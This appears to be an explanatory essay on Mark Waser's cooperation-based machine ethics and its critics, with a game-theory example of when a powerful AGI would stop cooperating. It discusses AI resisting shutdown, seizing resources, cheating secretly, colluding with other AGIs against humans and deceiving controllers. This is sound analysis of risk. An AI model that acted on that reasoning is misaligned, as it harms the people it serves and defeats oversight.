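# How alignment researchers received and criticized Mark Waser's cooperation-based ethics proposal

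## What Waser proposed in place of Friendly AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks, including ones new to it. Since about 2000, a small circle of researchers has argued over how to keep such a machine from harming people, and much of the argument concerns the goals its builders should give it. Mark R. Waser, a writer on machine ethics and AGI design, joined the argument with a 2008 conference paper and kept publishing on it into the 2010s. He held that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find cooperation to be in its own interest, and that builders should require an AGI to cooperate but otherwise leave it free to form its own goals. He wanted this to replace Friendly AI, the proposal of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then the Singularity Institute). Many of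 Waser's critics came from the circle around that institute and LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky started.

### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described design features meant to make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly". Such an AI's top goal is the good of humans, and every other goal serves it. For example, it would build a power station because people would benefit from the electricity, and it would drop the plan if they wouldn't.

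An advanced AI could rewrite its own code, so its top goal has to survive the rewriting. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky gave the builders three jobs: keep a well-specified goal fixed while the system modifies itself, choose something nice for the system to do, and find a framework for the fixed goal that does not wipe out the human species by default, which he thought was the hard part. An AI that tries to maximize presses of a reward button may fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers that represent reward, and one that learned to make humans smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces.

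Yudkowsky's proposal for the second job was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He explained it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but disappoint him. His "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. CEV extends this reasoning to all of humankind and to much more than facts. The AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be, and would act where those wishes agree.

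Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky also deliberately made preventing something take less agreement than steering humanity towards one particular future. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

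### Omohundro's drives

Waser's first target was Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine the same few intermediate aims, which he called basic drives. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later summarized the case for self-protection by arguing that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is turned off. Nobody has to program in a fear of death. Extra computers and money also help with chess, so the robot has a reason to gather both.

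In a conference talk he posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro said that without very careful design, the chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. But his published claim was only that AIs would probably behave this way *without explicit goals to the contrary*.

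### Waser's reply, step by step

Waser answered that November at a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, with *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008). In LessWrong comments from around 2010, which share a page with his post *SIAI, Yudkowsky, Friendly AI, CEV, and Morality*, he described the symposium paper as a reply to Omohundro and gave the core of his argument in three lettered steps. With his 2008 conclusion as a fourth, it runs:

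1. Agents have goals, and having goals is good for survival.
2. Cooperating with others helps an agent reach its goals.
3. Morality is what promotes cooperation, so an action's effect on cooperation decides whether it is moral.
4. A mind with enough foresight will see this and cooperate.

Step 2 has the same form as Omohundro's own reasoning. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, and making enemies gets it unplugged, then it should avoid making enemies. Waser in effect adds cooperation to the list of things that nearly every agent has reason to want. The argument depends on the premise that making enemies gets the robot unplugged, and much of the later criticism disputes that premise.

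Step 3 is more a definition than a finding, as Waser acknowledged when he wrote that he was proclaiming his moral basis, not slipping it in through the back door. Someone who thinks morality also covers beings with little to offer in return, such as newborns or most animals, will not accept it. For that reader, the argument shows at most that AGIs will cooperate, not that they will be good. That may be enough for human safety, provided AGIs benefit from cooperating with humans.

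The argument depends mostly on step 4. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a paper for the 2009 AGI conference, Waser (2008) summarized his earlier result by calling ethical behaviour an "attractor" for goal-driven systems. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. On this view, wrongdoing is a sign that a mind has not developed far enough, and Waser did attribute human wrongdoing to shortcomings in foresight and intelligence. On LessWrong he went further, arguing that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because the consequences of lacking it are too severe to overcome.

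Waser's main evidence was human beings. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), he looked back on the 2008 paper and called humans his existence proof against Omohundro, since anyone with enough foresight realizes that ignoring other people works only until they retaliate. But this proof shows only that intelligence and cooperation can go together, not that they must, and so it is compatible with everything Omohundro claimed. Humans are also an unusual sample. Waser himself cited the primatologist Frans de Waal's remark that people descend from a long line of animals that had to live in groups to survive. An AGI has no such ancestry, unless its builders supply a substitute.

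### Rational universal benevolence

By 2011 Waser was calling his alternative to Friendly AI "rational universal benevolence". Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in their survey of safety proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe this as the principle that the moral course of action is to cooperate while letting everyone freely pursue their own goals. An AGI under this principle would not have human-friendly behaviour as its only goal. It could have its own goals and form new ones, about prime numbers, deep-sea exploration or anything else, but its goals and actions would have to respect the principle, and it could not force others into a life they would disagree with.

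Everything Yudkowsky's Friendly AI does derives from the goal of benefiting humans, so it would have nothing left to do if it ran out of ways to help people. Waser's AGI can pursue its own projects, within limits set by the interests of others.

The two men also differ over why a machine would treat people well. The LessWrong wiki entry *Benevolence* (JoshuaFox, 2012) distinguishes benevolence as a terminal value, which an agent holds for its own sake, from benevolence as an instrumental value, which an agent holds because it serves some other end. Friendly AI requires the terminal kind. Waser's 2008 argument relies on the instrumental kind, which he and others would call enlightened self-interest. The AGI treats others well because doing so serves its own goals in the long run.

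Besides his moral complaint about CEV, Waser had a practical one. In his paper for the 2009 conference, he argued that humanity is too diverse for anyone ever to find a coherent, non-conflicting set of human goals to use as a machine's top-level goals. But because functioning societies exist, he thought it should be possible to find some common ground on which everyone can coexist. Yudkowsky had allowed for much of this. His scheme acts only where wishes cohere, can forbid things more easily than it can command them, and stops if there is too little agreement to work with. The remaining dispute is over how much agreement would be left and whether an AI could do anything useful with it.

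Waser's moral objection was that Friendly AI is itself selfish. He wrote that AGI research cannot ethically aim to produce slaves who solve the world's problems, and that it should aim to create companions. By 2014 he was blunter. He read Yudkowsky as willing to save humanity no matter how many other worlds and civilizations were lost as a result, and said that such a stance would mark humans as "selfish and immoral" and so add to the dangers they face.

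Yudkowsky's essay suggests two replies. He had said that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence", and if the machine is a process rather than a person, no one is enslaved. Waser thought this was an evasion that relabelled an entity to calm people's moral sense. The other reply seems stronger. CEV starts from the wishes of humankind, but it does not assume that humans would wish only for their own good. If people who knew more and thought longer would want machines and aliens to fare well, CEV would include that wish. The charge of selfishness therefore applies better to the procedure, which gives only humans a say, than to the outcome, which nobody knows.

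### A prediction and a design rule

Waser made two claims, which critics often treated as one. He predicted that sufficiently intelligent minds will cooperate, whoever builds them, and he recommended that builders give an AGI a duty to cooperate. Either claim could hold without the other. The built-in duty would be unnecessary if every AGI cooperated from its first day. If the prediction is false, the duty might still be the best thing to build, but the AGI would follow it only because it was engineered to.

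Both claims appear in the 2008 symposium paper, whose abstract presents ethics as an attractor and also warns that people will have to teach intelligent machines how to be nice to them and why. Two years later, Waser put the rule first. *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (Waser, 2010) proposed a hierarchy of motives that runs from an unchanging super-goal, "optimal for all (including the machines themselves)", down to reflex-like sensations and emotions. Built-in biases would keep behaviour reasonably correct even under error, malfunction or sabotage. These precautions suggest that Waser did not trust foresight alone. His plan is also closer to Yudkowsky's than the polemics suggest, since both men fix one goal at the top and differ over whose good it serves. In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a LessWrong post, Waser even claimed that his rules, inside Yudkowsky's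 goal architecture, would produce a Friendly AI.

By 2014 Waser had weakened his prediction. He still expected sociability to win eventually, but he granted that an AI with badly designed motives could be sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem". He added that moral sense, not rationality, holds humans in check. This is a sensible reason to build a moral sense into machines, but it also means that the human example gives much less support to step 4, which relied on foresight.

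Sotala and Yampolskiy's discussion shows how easily the two claims can be confused. They report both the prediction and the design rule under the heading of evolutionary invariants, meaning traits that would persist in AGIs under competition and would also make them treat humans well. They then criticize the whole group of proposals for expecting AGIs either to evolve altruism or to find it the most rational course. This criticism applies directly to the prediction but only indirectly to the rule, through the worry that an AGI might abandon its duty to cooperate or lose out to rivals that never had one.

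### An AGI that wants inhabited land

Suppose 3,000 people live in a river valley that would be a good site for an AGI's solar plant. An AGI with no safeguards would have the reason Omohundro describes to take the valley. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue more generally in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want for itself the resources that humans depend on.

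A Friendly AI running on CEV would have no goal for the valley beyond what people would want. It would consider whether humankind, including the residents, would favour the plant if they knew more and thought faster. If the residents refused to move because they believed the valley was safe, but the AI knew that the dam above them was failing, they would be in Fred's position, asking for the wrong box. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should not override a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he added that different precautions apply to machines. CEV therefore does not strictly rule out moving people against their stated wishes, though it makes doing so difficult, because the AI should listen for a "no" more readily than for a "yes". The residents would not have the final say, because CEV is based on the volition of humankind as a whole.

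Waser's rule allows the AGI to want the valley for its own reasons. It can offer the residents money or better houses elsewhere and tell them about the dam, but it may not drive them out. If 2,999 accept and one farmer will not sell, the AGI builds around the farm or finds another valley. An individual refusal therefore counts for more than it does under CEV, and the AGI may not reason about what the farmer would want if he were wiser.

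Without the rule, the AGI would have only the prediction, and the residents' safety would depend on its estimate of how much it would lose by seizing the valley. If the residents or their allies can retaliate, or have something to trade that the AGI needs, a far-sighted AGI has reason to make them an offer.

The rule is clear about eviction, but other cases are harder. The principle lets everyone pursue their goals freely, including the AGI, whose plans the farmer is now blocking. The AGI might also legally buy the water rights upstream and wait until the crops fail and the families willingly sell, one by one. The principle does not define force, so it is unclear whether the AGI has forced them into a life they would disagree with.

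## The LessWrong exchange over whether his rules were clear enough to build

LessWrong readers had already pressed Waser about undefined words in late 2010, when he posted a shorter set of rules there. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* takes its form from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that keep the robots in Asimov's stories from harming people. Slightly reworded, Waser's rules are:

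1. Do not be selfish.
2. Do not be short-sighted, and do not over-optimize.
3. Advance and fulfil as many conscious, willed goals as possible, and as wide a variety of them, with everyone else's goals counting the same as your own.

Waser claimed that CEV, Yudkowsky's scheme for acting on what humanity would want if it knew more, "converges" to something very similar. He wrote it out as a train of thought: I want what I want. I am a social creature, and a community best advances everyone's goals when its members behave ethically and it punishes those who don't, if only by refusing to help them. So I will behave ethically to get help and avoid interference.

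The post gives no argument that extrapolated humans would reach this conclusion, and nobody can run the extrapolation to check. The rules also leave out the thinker's reason for behaving well, which is that other people can help or punish. They only require the machine to care about everyone's goals. That makes them a better design, since the machine's good behaviour would not depend on anyone's power to punish it, but they do not accurately capture what Waser thought CEV would find.

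### Too confused to program

The first objection was that the post was too confused for a human to follow and "much too confused to program an AI with". Waser answered that people on LessWrong say "this is too confused" when they should admit that they don't understand and don't want to take the time. Told that the burden of clarity falls on the writer, he said that readers elsewhere, with less background, had found his posts clear. He also said that he had been a philosophy major 30 years earlier and had kept reading since, though he conceded that this was an argument from authority.

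Readers elsewhere may well have understood Waser, because people infer what others leave unstated. A programmer in 2010 would have had to write out the missing details, and the third rule omits an important one. It requires the machine to maximize a number but doesn't specify how to count it.

The same problem had come up in the comments on *Intelligence vs Wisdom*, an earlier post in which Waser defined wisdom as the ability to achieve a "maximal" number of goals. One reader replaced his key terms with invented words such as "vincredulcem" to see whether the definitions carried any meaning by themselves, and could not tell what they referred to. The reader also asked how anyone could count goals, and compared it to counting clouds. Waser replied using the invented words and explained that "maximal" meant largest in number and most diverse, in equal measure. He said he was fully aware that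 counting goals was difficult, but he offered no method for doing it.

How goals are counted matters because it decides what the AGI does. The farmer who will not make way for the AGI's solar plant might have one goal, keeping the farm, or a hundred if mending the fence and sowing the barley count separately. The AGI could list more goals than that in a second. Waser suggested breaking ties by preferring goals that make further goals possible and disfavouring goals that limit them. But electricity makes many goals possible, so the tie-breaker seems to favour evicting the farmer, which Waser's later principle of rational universal benevolence forbids.

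The reader who had asked about clouds also described a stranger outcome, which they called "theological fiction". A being that wanted to achieve as many goals as possible could split itself into many creatures with different goals and no knowledge of their origin, let them breed, and occasionally edit out the parts that were going wrong. The reader assumed Waser didn't mean this, but Waser replied that it was pretty close to what he had in mind. If so, the third rule gives a machine a reason to create new creatures with new goals, and the people already alive could become a tiny share of the total.

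### Over-optimizing

In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, the reader who found the post confused also criticized the second rule, "Don't over-optimize." The reader thought it seemed to mean only failing to improve things that should be improved. Waser replied that anyone who works with simulations has seen one run with every parameter in its normal range and then suddenly shoot off to extreme values because the programmer left out a minor detail, such as a line excluding a nearly impossible case. He also said that people plainly over-optimize when they chase money at the expense of happiness.

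Readers objected to Waser's money example. One wrote that someone who gives up happiness for money is making the mistake of optimizing the wrong thing, not of earning too well. On this view, an AI with Waser's rule would throw money away to avoid becoming too rich, rather than turn to making people happy. Waser dismissed this as "a classic case of a stupid super-intelligent AI". The objection was probably unfair to what he meant, but the rule as written does not specify what the AI should do instead.

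One reader suggested revising the rule to forbid over-optimizing one aspect "at the expense of overall utility", and Waser called this good phrasing. Another reader then argued that the rule was unnecessary because, in a system with a single top-level goal, the instruction "Optimize the top-level goal" already determines how far to pursue each subgoal. The reader also noted that this instruction specifies what to do rather than what to avoid. Waser accepted this as "clear, concise, and helpful".

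He may have conceded too much. The reader's point holds if the builders have written the top-level goal correctly, but his simulation example was about builders who hadn't. Suppose a program designs bridges for the lowest cost, and its programmers forgot to include wind. A little optimization produces ordinary bridges that are slightly cheaper, but a lot produces a bridge so thin that the first storm brings it down. Waser's warning has a definite meaning in this case, because a program that optimizes less does better.

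Waser was pointing at a real problem, and later writers have taken it seriously. *Don't over-optimize things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines over-optimization as too much optimization for a given purpose, and recommends thinking more about what to aim for and sometimes optimizing less hard. Machine-learning researchers worry about "reward hacking", in which, according to the philosophy paper *Against Proxy*, maximizing a simplified reward function leads to unexpected and often undesirable behaviour. But Waser's rule has no stopping point, and the machine cannot work one out from the faulty goal alone, because the bridge program's measure counts every thinner bridge as an improvement.

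### Selfishness and foresight in a machine

Another reader wrote that "selfish" has a natural meaning for humans because they start out with self-centred goals and balance them against others, such as improving their community, but an AI may have no self-centred goals. The reader asked whether an AI would be selfish if it made its creator happy at the expense of other humans, or if it favoured the creator's friends over humanity, or humanity over other animals. Waser did not answer these questions. He had complained throughout that readers kept inventing straw men, and this reader explained that such cases were meant to show what his wording allowed, not what he intended.

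His third rule would have resolved most of this. An AI that serves only its creator does not give everyone's goals equal weight, so it breaks the third rule whatever "selfish" means. Under the same rule, the verdict on animals depends on whether a cow's goals are "conscious and willed". But if the third rule is enough to decide these cases, the first adds nothing. Waser could have given the first rule a separate purpose by citing the hoarding and self-protection of Omohundro's chess robot, which a ban on selfishness might sensibly cover, but he doesn't do so in the post.

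One reader also criticized the warning against short-sightedness, saying that it addressed a human weakness and that some of the ways an AI might destroy humanity come from taking too long a view. In the comments on *Intelligence vs Wisdom*, Waser had argued that a mind with a single goal does not care about the long term, and that minds care more about it the more goals they have. A reader answered with a variant of the paperclip maximizer, LessWrong's stock example of an AI that wants only paperclips. This variant wants a single paperclip to last as long as physics allows, so it puts every available resource into preserving it and may plan for billions of years. The counterexample works, and it shows that a machine could pass a test for foresight without caring about anyone.

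### Whether ethics has a short rule at its core

Waser could leave his rules short because he thought that ethics was fundamentally simple. The opposing view, that human values are complex, was common at the Singularity Institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) complained that he could find no clear statement of the institute's case, so he wrote his own. In his reconstruction, the institute argued that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and become superhuman. It also argued that most possible minds do not fit "the complex, fragile human value system" well enough to keep humans around, so this AGI probably wouldn't either. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, which he did not.

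"Complex" means that human values have many parts and no short summary can replace them. "Fragile" means that losing or garbling one part can ruin the result, as in Yudkowsky's example of the tiny smiley faces. People might be unable to correct the mistake. Muehlhauser and Helm report that many researchers have argued that people could be unable to stop a self-improving AI from achieving its goals.

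In *SIAI, Yudkowsky, Friendly AI, CEV, and Morality*, Waser agreed with Goertzel that people's judgements about particular cases are complex, fuzzy and always shifting, but wrote that Yudkowsky had given no rational argument that the core of Friendliness is complex. He compared ethics with the Mandelbrot set, a shape that comes from one short formula. A number *c* is in the set if the results stay within a fixed range when you start with *z* = 0 and repeatedly replace *z* with *z*² + *c*. If *c* is 1, the results run 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so 1 is outside the set. If *c* is −1, they alternate between 0 and −1, so −1 is inside. Testing every point on a plane (*c* may be a complex number, which has two coordinates) produces a figure whose edge shows new detail at every magnification.

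Waser then imagined an observer who moves across the picture on a fixed path and is prone to colour illusions. The observer's reports would be even messier than human moral opinion, yet two simple formulas, one for the picture and one for the path, would underlie them. Moral opinion might likewise come from a few simple laws, or only one, as seen by biased people in a complicated world. He took people's ability to understand ethical demands at all as a sign that it does.

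The comparison shows that messy judgements don't prove a complicated rule, but it doesn't show that a simple rule exists. A telephone directory is irregular too, and nobody can shrink it to a formula. The fact that people find ethics comprehensible is also weak evidence for a simple rule. Children understand their native language with little effort, yet a full description of its grammar fills thick books, because the child's brain does work that a written description has to spell out. "Be fair" may be easy to follow for the same reason.

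Fragility is still a problem under this comparison, too. Changing *z*² to *z*³ produces a different figure, so a very short rule can still be easy to get wrong. Anyone who wants to build Waser's AGI also has to work backwards from the observer's distorted reports to the formula, which is far harder than drawing the picture from the formula.

The Mandelbrot formula can be short because squaring and adding already have exact meanings. Waser's candidate for the simple law judges actions by their effect on "cooperation", which has no such exact meaning. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a similar theory of human morality across 60 societies, which suggests that Waser's idea was respectable. But their theory uses games in which all players can gain to separate several problems of cooperation, each with its own solutions, and the resulting behaviours include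 helping kin and helping one's group. A mayor who gives a cousin a job at the town hall helps kin but may fail to help the group, so the mayor can't apply "promote cooperation" until somebody ranks the two. The word "goals" brings back the problem of counting, and "force" brings back the puzzle of the AGI that buys up the water rights and waits. Perhaps someone can define all three words, but the rule would then have to include the definitions and would no longer be short.

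Readers in 2010 seem to have assumed that a programmer would have to write such definitions by hand. Language models have since learned from human text to use words like "selfish" and "fair" much as people do, so "too confused to program" is now a weaker objection. But people disagree about whether buying the water rights counts as force, and a machine that learns the word from them will pick up that disagreement.

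### How the exchange ended

LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and a post with a low enough "karma" score is hidden. Waser closed *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* by wondering whether it would be "karma'd out of existence", and elsewhere he called the forum an echo chamber that slowed new ideas and alienated potential allies. He had some reason to be annoyed, since the comment that dismissed over-optimization quickly got four upvotes and his simulation example deserved a better hearing than it got. But readers had also written him a good deal of detailed criticism, and one pointed to posts that had challenged the forum's views more sharply without being hidden. An occasional visitor with no ties to the regulars told him that nobody could work out what he was talking about, despite some fairly sympathetic attempts.

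When another participant talked of banning his posts, Waser agreed to post less. He later apologized for behaving like "a bull in a china shop" and offered to help write a newcomers' guide. In *What I didn't get?*, he explained that he had misunderstood the voting and had not realized that "clear" and "confused" had very specific meanings on LessWrong. The apology did not change the three goals, and one reader who welcomed the new tone still had "no idea whether you actually changed your mind about anything".

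## The objection that a far stronger AGI would have no need to cooperate

Waser's prediction that AGIs will cooperate depends on people's power to help or punish them. In late 2010, while LessWrong readers were arguing with him about wording, Fox and Shulman questioned whether people would have that power over a far more capable mind in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010). They considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make a machine treat humans better: it might find kindness useful, have a lasting kindly disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately arrange for them.

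Waser's 2008 argument relies on kindness being useful. The LessWrong wiki entry on benevolence, which Fox edited as JoshuaFox, lists the usual reasons why it is. People cooperate to get something back, to earn a good reputation, or because their society punishes misbehaviour. These reasons all depend on what others can do to or for the agent, and Fox concluded that an AGI would have them only while humans are at "roughly equal power to it".

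In the entry, Fox also considered a change of heart that Immanuel Kant described, in which someone who was kind for personal gain comes to value kindness itself. Fox thought this unlikely in a powerful AGI. A machine that replaces its goals becomes less likely to achieve its current ones, so it has a reason to keep them.

### Horses and chess

Lincoln Cannon, who writes about human enhancement, heard Fox present the argument and replied in a blog post, *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). He agreed that people should engineer benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for it to emerge, but he disputed some of the reasoning.

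Fox had used horses to show the limits of kindness that depends on usefulness. Cannon answered that the animal rights movement is gaining influence, so Fox might be taking too narrow a view. This is a fair reply to the claim that the strong never care about the weak, but it doesn't help Waser's 2008 argument, because horses have not become better at rewarding or punishing people. If people treat horses better now, the reason is sympathy or principle, and Fox's question was whether a machine would have either.

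Cannon also doubted that a superintelligence would pursue a simple goal to the point of destroying everything else. He asked whether it could win at chess or cure cancer if it wiped out the setting in which those goals make sense. It seems that it could still win at chess, since a second computer can play the other side. The cancer example supports Cannon better, but a world without patients would also have no cancer, and whether that counts as a cure depends on how somebody wrote the goal.

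His last objection was that people and even existing programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context, so a mind too inflexible to do this might not count as superintelligent. He suspected that such a mind could not survive the evolutionary pressures that have made humans more benevolent. However, those pressures acted on creatures that needed one another, and Fox was asking about a machine that would not need others.

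### The survey's case against Waser

Sotala and Yampolskiy cover Waser's argument in four sentences. They report his view that sufficiently intelligent minds will become altruistic and cooperative for "game-theoretical and other considerations", and then describe rational universal benevolence. They discuss him alongside J. Storrs Hall, András Kornai and others with similar hopes.

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a player using the well-known tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Sotala and Yampolskiy's first criticism is that evolution favours a variant they call Machiavellian tit-for-tat, in which a player appears cooperative when that is useful and acts selfishly when they can get away with it. For example, a shopkeeper might give regular customers honest weight but cheat tourists. Sotala and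 Yampolskiy add that humans seem strongly disposed to behave this way.

Waser agreed about the disposition to cheat, and in his 2014 paper he cited the biologist Robert Trivers's view that humans evolved to deceive themselves so that they could cheat successfully. But he also cited the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who thought the real puzzle was why most people restrain their appetites most of the time, usually even when no social constraint applies. Both observations are probably right, but they don't settle whether a machine would cheat or restrain itself.

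The survey cites Fox and Shulman for the second criticism. Tit-for-tat is a good strategy when both players are equally powerful and have the same options. If an AGI became far more powerful than most humans, treating them well might no longer be in its interest.

Other AGIs might keep a strong one in check, but Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AGIs could cooperate with each other and still exploit humans together. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, for example, European powers negotiated peacefully over their claims in Africa without any African ruler taking part. People also can't count on seeing such a plan in advance. An AGI might let others inspect its workings to win their trust, but Sotala and Yampolskiy expect this pressure to last only while the AGI needs others more than they need it.

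### Studies of powerful people

Sotala and Yampolskiy also tried to test the power objection on humans. They reasoned that if exploiting the weak is evolutionarily useful, people should do it when they get the chance. They cited three psychology papers as evidence that people do.

In the oldest of these studies, *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had students act as managers in a simulated business and gave some of them powers such as raising pay or firing workers. These students thought less of their workers' performance and were more inclined to see the workers as objects to manipulate. Because Kipnis decided who got the powers, his result is evidence that power itself changes how people see those below them.

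In Van Kleef and colleagues' *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), participants told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners with a stronger sense of their own power felt less distress and compassion. This is weaker evidence about the effects of power, since people who feel powerful may differ from others in many ways.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a third paper, *Breaking the Rules to Rise to Power* (2011), by van Kleef and other colleagues, for the claim that people who feel powerful tend to ignore social norms. The paper does not fit this claim, because its four studies tested the reverse, whether breaking norms makes someone *look* powerful. Observers thought that people who put their feet on a table or dropped cigarette ash on the floor were more powerful than people who didn't.

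The human evidence shows only that people with power tend to undervalue weaker people and feel less for them. That is less than exploitation, and many people with power over others don't exploit them. The evidence also comes from a single species, as Waser's own did. The power objection is stronger if it rests on game theory instead.

### An illustration with payoffs

The numbers here are invented, to show how that logic works. Suppose an AGI and humankind meet in round after round of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can cooperate or defect and each gains in the short run by defecting. The AGI's payoffs are:

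- *R* = 3 in a round where both sides cooperate
- *T* = 5 in the round where it defects and the humans cooperate
- *P* = 1 in every round after that, because the humans never cooperate with it again

The AGI also cares somewhat less about later rounds. It multiplies a payoff by a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, for each round it has to wait, so a far-sighted AGI has a *w* close to 1. Cooperating forever is worth *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *w*). Defecting now is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when

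*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. An AGI with a weight of 0.8 gets 15 by cooperating and 9 by defecting, so it cooperates, as Waser would expect.

If the AGI becomes strong enough to get 2.8 per round without human cooperation, the threshold rises to 2/2.2, or about 0.91. The AGI with a weight of 0.8 still gets 15 by cooperating but now gets 16.2 by defecting. If its strength raises *P* to 3, the AGI can get as much alone as it can by cooperating with people, so the threshold is 1 and no weight below 1 is enough.

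Waser's argument relies on foresight to make an AGI cooperate, and here foresight helps to some extent. A very patient AGI cooperates at *P* = 2.8 even though it hardly needs people, so Fox's condition of roughly equal power is stricter than necessary. Cooperation depends on how much the AGI would lose if people stopped cooperating, and a much weaker partner may still supply something that is hard to replace. But once the AGI would lose nothing, foresight gives it no reason to cooperate, because it would lose nothing in later rounds either.

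Secret cheating has the same effect as strength. If *P* is 1 again, but humans notice a defection only one time in ten and otherwise go on cooperating, the threshold is still about 0.91. This is because a defection now lowers the AGI's average payoff in each later round by 0.2 instead of 2, as it did when *P* was 2.8. An AGI that is both strong and hard to catch would have even less reason to cooperate.

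The model favors Waser's proposal in one respect, since it keeps the prize for defecting at 5. A strong AGI might be able to seize far more than a weak one. If the prize were 50, the threshold would be about 0.96 even with *P* at 1. On the other hand, the humans in the model can only withdraw their cooperation. If they could also do serious damage, *P* would be lower and the AGI would have more reason to cooperate.

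### How Waser answered

Waser's original defence was that a community punishes members who don't cooperate. The power objection is that, even if this is true, the punishment may not hurt a far stronger AGI. Waser could reply that a community of other AGIs would still be able to hurt a strong one, but that would protect people only if the other AGIs cared how it treated people. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly think that having AGIs police each other is useful only if the group's goals and values are compatible with human ones.

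Waser gave a different answer in a LessWrong comment on the same page as his post *SIAI, Yudkowsky, Friendly AI, CEV, and Morality*. He rejected the claim that intelligence can go with any values, and asked whether his opponent would also say that it can go with any degree of rationality or effectiveness. The question was reasonable, since some combinations of traits may well be impossible. But he argued that high intelligence requires empathy because lacking it has severe consequences, and an AGI that people cannot threaten might escape those consequences.

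"Empathy" can also mean either understanding what others feel and want or caring about it. A swindler needs to understand the victim, and a very intelligent machine would probably be good at that kind of empathy, but it would not have to care. Similarly, the philosopher Leonard Dung expects in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a superintelligent system with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however capable of moral judgement it was.

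In 2014 Waser responded to Fox and Shulman by name. He summarized their reply to his argument about retaliation as asking what happens if the AI is so powerful that puny humans can't threaten it. Citing the social scientist Scott Page, he answered that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one. He concluded that sociability would win in the end whether or not anyone could threaten the AI.

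This is his best answer, because it no longer relies on punishment. In the payoff example, it amounts to claiming that *P* always stays below *R*, since even the strongest mind loses something when it loses its partners. But the loss might be small, and the partners need not be human, since an AGI that wanted different viewpoints could build different AGIs. Waser also conceded that sociability might take time to prevail, and people who died before then would not benefit.

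Waser conceded more to his critics when he discussed size. He wrote that the largest problems facing humanity are immense corporations that the law requires to behave like sociopaths, and governments that small groups of selfish people have captured. Corporations consist of people with ordinary human foresight, so if he was right about them, the foresight he had relied on in 2008 can fail when an agent has great power. His remedy was an unbreakable emotional rule that no self should want to be without peer. The rule would keep power roughly equal, as Fox said cooperation requires, but only among the AGIs. A dozen equally powerful AGIs would satisfy it even if they were all far more powerful than humanity.

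None of these answers addresses the survey itself. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, invited LessWrong readers to comment on an early version, but the discussion shows no sign of a reply from Waser. He did see the work in some form, because the published survey thanks him for comments, though it doesn't report what they were. His 2014 paper does not cite the survey. Another of his papers, *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence*, reverses Fox and Shulman's title, but he presented it in 2011, before the survey's draft appeared. There seems to be no direct answer to the point about Machiavellian tit-for-tat or the point about AGIs jointly exploiting humans.

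### Building the duty in

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relying on traits that survive competition would not preserve the full range of human values, and might not even ensure human survival. They called the approach unworkable and left it off their list of promising proposals. The medium-term proposals on that list were regulation, merging with machines, confining AGIs, AGIs that only answer questions, and built-in motivational weaknesses. The long-term proposals were machines that learn human values and machines with human-like minds.

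The survey lists Waser under human-like minds, separately from his argument about cooperation, for his 2009 proposal to study what evolution produced and build an AGI as close to the human model as possible. It cautions that a small departure from the human norm might produce values most people would reject, and that humans themselves have a long record of abusing power.

The separate treatment makes sense because the power objection weakens Waser's rule for builders much less than it weakens his prediction. If builders succeed in giving an AGI a duty to cooperate, it will treat people well even when it has nothing to gain from them. Builders can also change what the machine has to gain. According to the survey, Fox's co-author Shulman proposed giving AGIs goals that are easy to satisfy. Such a machine would gain almost nothing by seizing more resources, so in the payoff example *T* would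 fall almost to *R* and the threshold almost to zero. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that it might still have an incentive to deceive its controllers to keep them from cutting off its reward.

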